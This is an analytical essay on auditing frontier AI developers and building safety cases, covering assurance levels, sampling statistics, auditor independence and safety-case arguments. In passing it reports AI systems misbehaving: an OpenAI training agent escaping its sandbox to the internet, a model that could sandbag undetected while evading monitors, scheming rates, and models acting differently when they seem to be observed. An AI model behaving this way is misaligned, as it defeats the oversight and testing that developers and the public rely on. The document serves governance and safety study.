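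The auditor then needs criteria. The developer's framework might promise that a model's safety case will stay accurate after release, but an auditor can't score that promise as it stands. Homewood and colleagues describe how to translate such promises into controls, specific measures that a company either has or hasn't put in place. In their example, the controls include two named people who watch over the safety case, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. The auditor tests a random set of controls for each promise. The weakness of this method is that the company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls. The company could hold every meeting and still let the safety case go out of date, so the auditor should ask whether the controls are enough to fulfill the promise before testing any of them.

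Another method is to grade processes by maturity on a five-point scale. For example, a developer might have promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capability levels. It would score one if it hardly forecast anything, and three, a common target, if it made forecasts consistently and used them in its decisions. Grading suits vague promises better than yes-or-no controls do, but it relies more on the auditor's judgement.

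Next, the two sides settle access. Homewood and colleagues sort an auditor's sources into four tiers:

- structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, which show how the company intends to run itself;
- procedural sources, such as approval emails and internal reports, which show that a process exists;
- operational sources, such as staff interviews and walkthroughs, which show how people follow the process in practice;
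- technical sources, such as logs, test results and the model itself, which let the auditor check claims directly.

The later tiers give better evidence but expose more secrets. Homewood and colleagues mention an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's data. Developers can reduce this risk by vetting auditors, dividing the most sensitive material among them and logging every file they open.

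More documents don't always help, though. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. If he is right, the Illinois act has a serious gap because it doesn't mention interviews.

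Auditors should choose their own tests and register them in advance, for the same reason that developers should file their scoring rules first. Auditors should also keep enough notes for another auditor to repeat the work. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors may.

The auditor then compares the evidence with the criteria and drafts findings, for example that 11 employees used the model for ordinary work two days before the safety committee approved it. The developer can reply before the report is final. It might correct a factual error by showing that the 11 were testers, or ask for a softer conclusion by arguing that two days hardly matter. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor correct errors, record the company's other objections and send remaining disputes to a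 process such as arbitration. Developers may also fix problems before publication. This is good for safety, but if the report leaves out faults the company has already fixed, readers will think its routines were better than they were.

The final report gives the auditor's opinion, with the scope, the level of assurance, the reasoning and any reservations. The board and relevant executives should get the full report, and in some cases a regulator should too. The public might get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. Where no law applies, a company may publish much less. Nuclear operators review one another through an industry association and keep the results confidential, though a plant may announce that a review took place. Confidentiality probably makes staff more candid, but it leaves outsiders with almost no assurance.

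An audit opinion also goes out of date, some parts sooner than others. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and findings about who has the authority to stop a release last longest. They put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three new models will come out between annual reports. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to lapse when those conditions change materially. But there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material.

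### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell how much work went into an auditor's opinion. They describe their cost estimates as loose.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its chain of thought and see a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | $300,000 to $600,000 |
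| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Adds a partial view inside the model, samples of logs, records of computing use, past incidents and interviews across the company | That the sampled areas are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release rule | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years. Adds full access to all models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
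| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Adds several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor relies so heavily on the company's word that some professions wouldn't call the work an audit, but the auditor can still find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. AAL-2 auditors draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they gathered themselves, and can also catch sloppy work, test results the company chose because they were favourable, and policies that nobody follows. Neither level is likely to uncover a determined fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a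 near-term goal for the leading companies.

The Illinois audit would probably fall between these two levels, depending on what the auditor can negotiate. A law that specified a level would settle this.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 to be very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. One reason is that the auditor must know that nothing important is missing. An employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors could reduce the uncertainty by accounting for computing power. If a company's chips could do 100 units of work in a year and the auditor can trace 97 of them, a hidden training run can't have used more than three. But proving what the 97 units were for is hard, and the techniques for doing so aren't ready for frontier systems.

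Secrecy is another obstacle, because the information that would reassure an auditor is often worth stealing. Zero-knowledge proofs could partly solve this by letting a company prove a statement about its system without revealing anything else, but they currently need too much computation to be practical at this scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, have tried a system that keeps each side's secrets from the other during an evaluation, but only on small models not used in production.

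The last obstacle is that the top two levels require conclusions to stay true from day to day, so auditors need tools that detect changes without giving intruders a way in. Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but those dates now look optimistic. An AAL-3 auditor could examine anything, while even METR, with employee-level access at Anthropic, cannot examine the design of the models.

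### How much does a clean sample prove?

An AAL-2 auditor reads only some of the records and draws conclusions about the rest. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of all records contain a breach, and that the auditor draws $n$ of them at random. The chance that all $n$ are clean is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a breach rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, the auditor needs enough clean records to make that chance 5% or less:

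$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05.$$

For $p = 0.05$, the smallest sample that works is 59, because $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. An auditor who draws 59 records and finds no breach can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all records contain one. When $p$ is small, the formula simplifies to

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean records. If each record takes 20 minutes to read, the auditor can finish 59 in about 20 hours, but 30,000 would take one person more than five years.

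A sample of 59 records is very good at exposing frequent lapses but nearly useless for finding rare ones. If staff skipped a required approval one time in five, the chance of drawing 59 clean records would be about two in a million. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, that showed a "loss of control". If those 80 were scattered among a million agent runs, a total chosen only for illustration, an auditor who read 3,000 random runs would have a 79% chance of seeing none of them.

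The arithmetic also assumes that the auditor draws from a complete list. A sample of OpenAI's monitored jobs, however large, would have missed the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach. Another assumption is that the auditor recognises every breach in the sample. If the auditor overlooks half of them, 59 apparently clean records show only that the rate is below about 10%. Finally, the arithmetic assumes that the draws are independent, but 59 alerts from one night shift mostly show how that shift behaves.

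Auditors can find more rare failures per hour if, instead of sampling at random, they run drills, attack the safeguards themselves, read every incident report, or use software to search all the logs. A single confirmed breach is enough to prove that a rule was broken. But if a search finds nothing, auditors can't estimate how often breaches occur unless they know how many the search would miss. Audits therefore provide strong evidence of whether a developer routinely follows its rules, but weak evidence about rare failures, which most frontier AI laws aim to prevent.

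### Who does the auditing?

A company's internal auditors could do much of the routine checking. Unlike an ordinary compliance team, an internal audit team reports directly to the board, and companies listed on stock exchanges commonly have one. The EU code asks signatories to assign responsibility for giving the board assurance about how the company manages systemic risk, and an internal audit team could take on that role. Gomez and colleagues compare an in-house team, an outside provider, and a mixture in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in specialists. They find that the mixture makes it easier to limit who sees the most sensitive information while keeping some independence.

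Internal auditors are there all year, so they can follow alerts every week and check that each fix lasts. However, they work for the company, and their reports usually stay inside it. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough to reassure the public. Internal auditors could usefully do most of the testing, with an outside auditor repeating a random part of it.

Homewood and colleagues compare accountants, AI evaluators, consultants, AI audit firms, security auditors and law firms as outside reviewers of safety frameworks. None has everything the job requires. The four largest accounting firms know how to check compliance and protect secrets but know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had no experience of compliance reviews when the comparison appeared in 2025. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing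 an accounting firm with an evaluator. Pairing can make it unclear who is responsible, so one lead auditor should answer for the whole report.

An outside review has benefits beyond its report. People tend to do better work when they expect an audit, and some will tell an outsider about a problem they never raised with senior management. Others will be afraid to speak, so an auditor shouldn't read silence in interviews as agreement.

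Governments could also do some of the auditing. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) studied nine audit regimes, including those for aircraft and for cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves where risks were severe and uncertain, information was sensitive and a few firms dominated the market. The paper therefore recommends that public bodies take a direct part in tests that look inside AI models, and leave most audits of governance and security to private firms under public oversight. It estimates that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of public staff. The study describes who audits what but doesn't measure which arrangement works best, so its recommendation is plausible but untested.

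### What outside reviewers have found so far

In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR examined Anthropic's methods, test results, safeguards and information about how people used the models. It also read an unredacted version of the report, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. This told METR more than it could have learned from what Anthropic chose to publish, but it still worked largely from material that Anthropic supplied. Brundage and colleagues report that access in such pilots had until then included only one staff interview, and that reviewers had to accept some claims on the company's private assurance. With that access, a reviewer can find a flaw in the company's argument but probably can't discover a system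 that the company left out.

An audit of an early version of a model can't establish that the safeguards on the final version work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that when AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting round the model's safeguards, after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified severe attacks of this kind. But AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely mostly on OpenAI for the claim that the new safeguards were strong. A duty to let the same testers repeat the attack on the final version would have allowed AISI to check that claim itself, though it would probably have caused a few days' delay.

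OpenAI's November agreements may produce deeper reviews. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though ITPro reports that it will also publish what it learns. Goodfire's work is useful but closer to advice than to an audit. A firm that has helped debug a model would be a poor choice to audit it later.

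### Can anyone trust an auditor whom the developer pays?

An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to go easy on the client. Even an evaluator who takes no money may worry about losing access to future models. Illinois bans payment that depends on an audit's result. Rules could also require auditors to disclose financial ties and impose a waiting period before people move between the auditor and the company. Other professions treat it as a warning sign when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor could hardly stay below that threshold.

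It would be better if someone other than the developer paid for the audit. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry among the options, but recommend none because the evidence is limited to a few studies, such as an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Insurers have a financial interest in estimating risk accurately, but some have begun to exclude AI from their policies. A levy looks more promising, provided that the fund also chooses the auditor, because an auditor chosen by the developer would still have a reason to please it.

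Embedding evaluators in the company improves their access, but it carries the same risk to independence as resident inspection. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that it was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects political and commercial concerns to decide what gets redacted, so it is more important that reviewers can comment publicly on the redactions, as METR could in 2025.

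Access is less useful to auditors if the model behaves differently with them. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models change their behaviour depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models' answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it has no sign that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't let anyone anticipate new problems. Auditors need both samples of ordinary use, which show how the model usually behaves, and deliberate attacks, which are more likely to expose rare failures.

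Models change faster than audit reports, but this mainly affects claims about the models themselves. Auditors can check a company's governance once or twice a year, review decisions after each major release or incident, and use software to detect changes in a live system. A developer can still change the safeguards after a test and release the model before anyone can repeat the test, a problem AISI ran into.

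The shortage of auditors will take longer to fix. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20, while AISI reported more than 100 technical staff. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which few of these groups could manage alone. Brundage and colleagues think that if auditors recruited from accounting, security and universities, there could soon be enough people for broad coverage at the lower assurance levels, but not at the higher ones.

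If laws increase demand for audits faster than the supply of competent auditors grows, weak firms will fill the gap. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose tiered accreditation, with separate endorsements for fields such as biosecurity. They also propose a body that inspects auditors and can revoke their credentials, modeled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. Early on, such a body could give two accredited teams the same records and compare their conclusions. If the teams often disagreed, the accreditation would be worth little, and it would be better to learn that before regulators relied on it.

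## What can a safety case establish?

Most laws on frontier AI aim to prevent rare disasters, but an audit gives only weak evidence about such disasters. In a safety case, the developer has to argue directly that a disaster is unlikely enough. The credibility of that conclusion depends on the weakest steps in the argument, which are easier to find in a worked example.

The developer in the running example can't argue that its new model is too weak to do serious harm, because the model is good at finding software vulnerabilities. But suppose it released a weaker model a year earlier and used that argument then.

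### A safety case for the weaker model

Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument, and they expect early safety cases for frontier AI to rely on it. Developers' safety frameworks already contain much of it, and researchers know more about testing for dangerous abilities than about showing that a capable model is safe. The argument also doesn't depend on what users want or how the model is disposed to behave, because neither matters if the model can't carry out or assist a deadly attack.

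The developer begins with the top claim that, for the next year, releasing this model to the public won't create an unacceptable risk of a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people or more. Following the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer treats a yearly probability of $10^{-7}$ (one in ten million) or higher as unacceptable.

The next part of the safety case is the context in which the model is used. People use the model through a website, and the weights stay inside the company. The model can run code in a closed environment but can't reach other computers. A digital fingerprint identifies the exact version. If any of these conditions changes, the argument may no longer hold.

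The developer then breaks the top claim into sub-claims, all of which have to be true. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would overturn a claim, and it is good practice to write down the defeaters before a critic does.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has found every route by which the model could contribute to such an attack | Studies of past attacks, and interviews with people who defend hospitals and power grids | An expert describes a plausible route that isn't on the list |
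| A model below the developer's capability thresholds would add too little to matter on any route | Experiments that compare attackers with and without a model, and expert advice on each threshold | Unskilled attackers get much further with a model than the experts expected |
| This model is below every threshold | Tests on practice networks, and attempts by outside testers with their own tools | A second team gets much higher scores, or finds signs that the model held back |
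| It will stay below them for a year | Forecasts of the gains from better tools, better prompts and further training | A new technique uses up the whole margin in three months |
| People can use the model only under the stated conditions | Access logs, security tests and matching fingerprints | Somebody steals the weights and retrains the model |

The table leaves out the arguments, which connect the evidence to the claims. Suppose the model solved 2 of 40 tasks on a practice network. To conclude that it is below the threshold, the developer has to argue that the tasks are no harder than a real attack, that the testers tried hard enough, and that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose. Each of these is a further claim with its own defeaters.

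*Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds this step missing from a template for a cyber inability argument that Goemans and colleagues at AISI published in 2024. In the template, a claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. If a conclusion comes straight from test scores, a reviewer who disagrees with it has no reasoning to examine. Many engineers draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a system of linked boxes for claims, reasoning and evidence, partly because it makes a missing step easy to see.

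The first two sub-claims are probably the weakest. No test can show that a list of threats is complete. Buhl and colleagues describe justifying the thresholds as one of the main difficulties of an inability argument, and they say the available methods, such as expert surveys and experiments with human attackers, are still at an early stage. They also leave open how to count defensive uses. A model that helps criminals find holes in software also helps the software's owners find them, and the net effect depends on who acts faster.

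### What replaces inability?

The new model scores above the cyber threshold, so the third sub-claim is false and the developer can't reuse the old safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four categories: the model is unable to cause the harm, safeguards prevent the harm, the model could cause the harm but reliably won't, or other, credible AI systems have judged the model safe.

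For a public release, a safeguards argument might claim that the model refuses most dangerous requests, that a monitor blocks most of what the model wrongly answers, and that staff cut off persistent attackers. Some rough numbers show which of these matters most. OpenAI's tests found that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. Suppose that another developer's model does equally well, and that a second AI blocks 95% of the dangerous answers that remain. If the two layers fail independently, the share of attempts that succeed is

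$$0.085 \times 0.05 = 0.00425,$$

or about 1 in 235. That sounds good, but somebody who tries 100 times has a 35% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. If the developer closes the account after five attempts and the attacker can't open another, the chance falls to about 2%. The developer should therefore give at least as much evidence about how quickly it stops persistent attackers as about how often the model refuses.

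These averages stop being useful once someone finds a technique that works every time, as AISI's testers did with GPT-5.5 after six hours. A safety case for the new model would need evidence from skilled attackers who had days or weeks, as well as scores on a fixed list of requests.

Arguing from the model's dispositions is harder. The developer might point to good behaviour in tests and limited use, and to records of what it rewarded during training. But a model that recognises tests may behave well only because it is being tested. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect safety cases to rely increasingly on an understanding of how a model works internally, though they wrote in 2024 that even developers lacked this understanding. Relying on another AI's verdict leaves most of the problem unsolved, since the developer must then argue that the second AI is competent and honest.

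One safety case can use different arguments for different harms. A model that is very good at attacking software may be bad at biology, so the developer could use an inability argument for biological weapons and a safeguards argument for cyberattacks. The mixture can also change over a model's life. OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least certain how a model will behave, and gives more weight to the model's own alignment and system-level controls as access widens. This order is sensible if each stage produces new evidence about the model's behaviour, since good conduct in a sealed environment doesn't show what a model will do with access to company email.

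### Can tests show a risk of one in ten million?

As the previous section showed, a tester needs about $3/p$ trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of $p$ with 95% confidence. For a yearly disaster probability of $10^{-7}$, that means about 30 million years of use without a disaster.

Running many copies of the model at once doesn't help, because the limit applies to everything the model does in the world during a year. If people hold 10 billion conversations with it in that time, the average chance that a conversation leads to the disaster must be below $10^{-17}$. Ruling out a higher rate would take about $3 \times 10^{17}$ test conversations, which is again 30 million years' worth of use. The tests would also have to reproduce real attackers and real hospitals.

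A developer can do better by splitting the disaster into steps. Suppose it expects 20 serious attempts a year to use the model for a deadly attack. One attempt in 1,000 gets the help it needs, one in 100 of those produces a working attack, and one in 2,000 working attacks kills 1,000 people. The expected number of disasters a year, which at this size is almost the same as the yearly probability, is

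$$20 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{2{,}000} = 10^{-7}.$$

These invented figures put the model exactly at the limit, so it would fail. Tests could support the first fraction with about 3,000 realistic attempts and no successes. The other fractions would have to come from history and expert judgement. If the experts were wrong by a factor of ten about any one step, the estimate would be too. The calculation is still worth doing because it shows which guesses the conclusion depends on.

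The argument as a whole might also be mistaken. If $D$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(D) = P(D \mid A)\,P(A) + P(D \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose that the risk is zero if the argument is sound, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000. The overall yearly risk is then $0.01 \times 0.0001 = 10^{-6}$, which is ten times the limit. To get below the limit, the developer would have to be more than 99.9% sure of its whole argument, including the claim that its list of threats is complete, and nobody can honestly claim to be that sure for a frontier model today.

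A safety case can have a more modest aim, and Buhl and colleagues expect early ones to use qualitative objectives or proxies such as capability thresholds. A developer could also argue that its model adds no more risk than models already on sale, just as makers of self-driving cars often argue that their cars are at least as safe as human drivers. This kind of claim is much easier to support with tests. But if every developer compares its model with the previous one and allows a small increase in risk, the total risk can grow a great deal even though every release passes.

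Other industries also use a middle region of risk, in which the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests this principle for frontier AI, where even a tiny chance of human extinction might otherwise count as infinitely bad. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is disproportionate and the developer can never stop reducing the risk. The principle helps only if somebody puts a finite value on the catastrophe, and the developer shouldn't be the one to choose it.

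### Ten claims at 95%

Most safety cases contain far more than five sub-claims. Suppose there are ten, the argument needs all of them, and the developer is 95% certain of each. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

A reader who looked at the claims one at a time might accept every one and still have only 60% confidence in the argument.

Independence is an assumption, and without it the guaranteed minimum is lower. Each claim has a 5% chance of being false. In the worst case these chances never overlap, so they add up to 50%. In general, if claim $i$ has probability $p_i$,

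$$P(\text{all true}) \ge 1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i),$$

which gives $1 - 10 \times 0.05 = 0.50$ here. At the other extreme, all ten claims might depend on one assumption, for example that the model isn't hiding its abilities. They would then be true or false together, and confidence in the whole would be 95%. To guarantee 95% whatever the dependence, the developer would need to be 99.5% certain of each claim.

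These figures measure confidence in the argument, not the probability that the model is safe. The model could be safe even if one of the claims is false, perhaps because no attacker is interested in it. But a safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, so the developer can't rely on such luck.

Adding safeguards can raise confidence if any one of them would be enough to prevent harm. If a sandbox and a monitor each have a 95% chance of preventing harm and fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 99.75%. If they tend to fail together, it may be only 95%. OpenAI describes its protections as layers that reduce reliance on any single safeguard, so the confidence they add depends heavily on whether they fail independently.

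OpenAI's safeguards were not independent before the Hugging Face breach. The company had trusted the sandbox enough to remove the usual safeguards, and its monitors were off. An engineer who multiplied the failure rates of the sandbox and the monitor, as if they were independent, would have badly underestimated the risk. A safety case should therefore treat the independence of its safeguards as a claim that needs evidence, such as drills in which staff switch off one layer and check whether the others still work.

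### Review and expiry

Buhl and colleagues recommend that different parts of a company write, review and stress-test a safety case. The reviewer has to ask whether the top claim would follow if all the sub-claims were true, and then whether the evidence supports each sub-claim.

The case in the table would fail at the first question. Its second sub-claim is that a model below the thresholds would add "too little to matter", but the top claim sets a limit of one in ten million, and the case doesn't connect the two. The developer would have to put a number on "too little" or choose a less exact objective. If it did, the reviewer would then check the evidence, perhaps by rerunning some of the tests and hiring a second team to try to get higher scores from the model.

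There is no agreed standard for passing such a review, and experts disagree about how much assurance the existing methods give. Buhl and colleagues still want developers to write safety cases now, because doing so will improve the methods, but they warn decision-makers not to rely on these cases until the methods are more robust. However, if nobody can write an adequate safety case for a very capable model, they see that as a reason to hold back the model rather than abandon the requirement.

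A safety case also needs upkeep after approval. The developer should watch for real-world results that contradict its claims. If it argued that a safeguard stops a certain share of dangerous requests, it should measure the share that the safeguard stops in use. It should also list the events that would void the case. For the weaker model, these might be:

- a new version of the model, or new tools that let it reach other systems;
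- access for a wider group than the context describes;
- a score above a threshold in any credible test, including one by outsiders;
- the theft of the weights;
- the end of the year.

Some of these events can happen without the developer doing anything. For example, four months after release, somebody might publish free software that makes the model much better at planning attacks. The fourth sub-claim would then be false, and the developer should restrict the model until it has repaired the argument. Keeping the model on sale while writing a new safety case would reverse the burden of proof.

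Withdrawing a product that millions of people use would be very disruptive, and a developer that has no other option will be tempted to decide that the event wasn't serious. It would be better to agree on smaller steps in advance, such as switching off the model's ability to run code, and to name the person who must take them.

If a safety case fails during a training run, the developer may have to respond within minutes. An agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached the internet on 20 September 2026, which would have immediately invalidated any safety case that relied on the sandbox being sealed. Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert.

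### Should the argument start before training?

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most work on AI safety cases starts too late. They come from safety engineering, where a safety case covers a system's whole life. They find that in the AI literature, the developer typically finishes a model, tests it and then argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing wrong. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, focus on deployment decisions.

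They compare this with aircraft engines. Manufacturers do test engines, for example by checking how they cope with bird strikes, but the case for an engine's safety also draws on the engineering decisions that came before. Feakins and his co-authors add that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power. If the researchers don't also adopt those industries' methods, the comparison gives them no support. (Whether safety cases worked well in those industries is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

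Their alternative starts with a list of hazards. For each one, the developer first tries to eliminate it, then to make it less likely or less harmful. A named risk owner must then accept the remaining risk or pay for more work. The team records all this in a hazard log. In their example, the top claim is that a frontier system won't lead to a catastrophic impact. They divide this claim into two hazards, which are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims but doesn't. For each hazard, they list controls during development, during deployment and afterwards.

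This would have changed what the developer with the vulnerability-finding model asked, as well as when. A year before release, it could have asked whether to train the model on large collections of attack code, or whether to reward it for breaking into practice systems. With internal use a week away, undoing either choice would mean expensive retraining, so the developer can only add safeguards or wait.

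One answer to the critique is that the early AI literature isn't that narrow. Buhl and colleagues recommend sketching the argument during design, using it to find gaps and to choose safeguards, and updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the discussion too brief.

A more serious answer is that AI models aren't much like engines. An engineer can calculate fairly well how a thicker blade will behave, but nobody can reliably predict how a change to the training data will affect a model's behaviour. Records of careful decisions are therefore weaker evidence about an AI model than about an engine, and the argument has to rely more on tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* accepts that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will be hard to apply to frontier AI. As an example of risk reduction, it cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut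 the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer doesn't share, from over 10% to under 1%. But the rate comes from tests that a model might recognise as tests, and even a true rate of 1% could be far too high for a model with dangerous abilities.

Feakins and his co-authors are right to favor an early start, mostly because it leaves more ways to make the model safe. It helps less with proving that the finished model is safe.

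### Does arguing for safety distort the evidence?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has a different objection. As *Clear, Compelling Arguments* summarises it, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead.

A team whose job is to argue that a model is safe has a reason to run the tests it expects to pass and to stop looking for problems once the argument seems complete. Months of writing the argument also make its conclusion harder to give up. A team that only had to report what it knew about the risk would be freer to write that the evidence was mixed.

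Feakins and his co-authors reply that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly. Safety engineers have long complained about "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision already made. Feakins and his co-authors argue that in a proper safety case, the team gathers evidence about risks throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants.

The reply addresses when the evidence arrives but not what the team wants it to show. Engineers who have kept a hazard log for a year may be even keener to see their model released. It would help if the developer listed the defeaters before running the tests, published or at least preserved dissenting views, and paid a separate team to break the argument. It would also help to let the people writing the case conclude that the model isn't safe enough without treating this as a failure.

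Clymer and colleagues briefly suggested having reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that an opposing argument would be useless to a reviewer. A frontier developer knows far more than its reviewers, who may not notice what the safety case leaves out. Paying a few well-informed people to argue the other side seems a cheap way to find those omissions.

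Greenblatt's proposal also has a weakness. If the evidence comes without an argument, whoever decides whether to release the model has to work out what it implies, perhaps in a meeting that nobody records. Writing that reasoning down would at least let outsiders check it for mistakes.

### What have developers done so far?

In 2024, Anthropic sketched parts of possible safety cases for a model more dangerous than any it then had. In its scenario, tests can no longer rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe, underperform on purpose in tests, or undermine the systems that monitor it. The sketches are now mainly of historical interest, but the scenario is still relevant. OpenAI has evidence that Astra, a released model, could underperform on purpose without being detected when pushed to evade its monitors.

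Anthropic's policy in 2025 called for an "affirmative case" about a sufficiently capable model. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. This is close to a safety case in substance, though Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Google DeepMind's framework also includes safety cases. Under its 2025 text, when a model reaches an alert threshold, a body such as the company's AGI Safety Council reviews and approves the response plan. Both companies made someone senior accountable for the decision, but an internal council cannot replace an outside reviewer.

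OpenAI gave more detail in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, eight days after the escape from its sandbox. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

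The guidelines are a list of practices, but one can arrange much of the list as an argument. The top claim would be that the run won't cause serious harm. Three sub-claims could support it:

- **The model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.** OpenAI asks for automated and manual reviews of the training data, and for checks that the training doesn't reward cheating. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it also asks for an analysis of earlier runs and for stress tests of the worst cases.
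- **If it tried, it couldn't get out.** The evidence here is repeated attacks on the sandbox and the surrounding infrastructure, using partly trained versions of the model. The Indian Express reports that the attacks should also cover every service the model could touch during training, such as an internet cache.
- **If it got out, staff would stop it in time.** OpenAI asks for live monitoring that misses very little, and for alerts that call somebody on duty and pause the run automatically. It also wants transcripts in storage that nobody can later alter, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

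The operational part of the guidelines addresses part of Greenblatt's worry. According to Mowshowitz, it includes approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and a "pre-mortem" in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and record their dissent. The documentation must also account for the remaining risks, and OpenAI must be able to pause a run and roll it back.

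These are good practices, and most of them leave records that an auditor could check. But for a safety case, the developer still has to explain how much risk reduction is enough and why the practices together achieve it. Mowshowitz doubts that the full list of practices would amount to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on a list of risks. He also wants a model's attempt to do something forbidden to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. He is right, since a blocked attempt is direct evidence against the first sub-claim. A developer that counted only successful escapes would learn of the problem after two of its three sub-claims had failed.

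The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. Feakins and his co-authors criticise this sort of division because choices made during training affect every later stage. Still, OpenAI's proposal starts much earlier than a safety case for release would. By November, the company was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. OpenAI could meet the objection by continuing to use the same document after training, so that whoever approves internal use sees which claims from the training stage turned out to be false.

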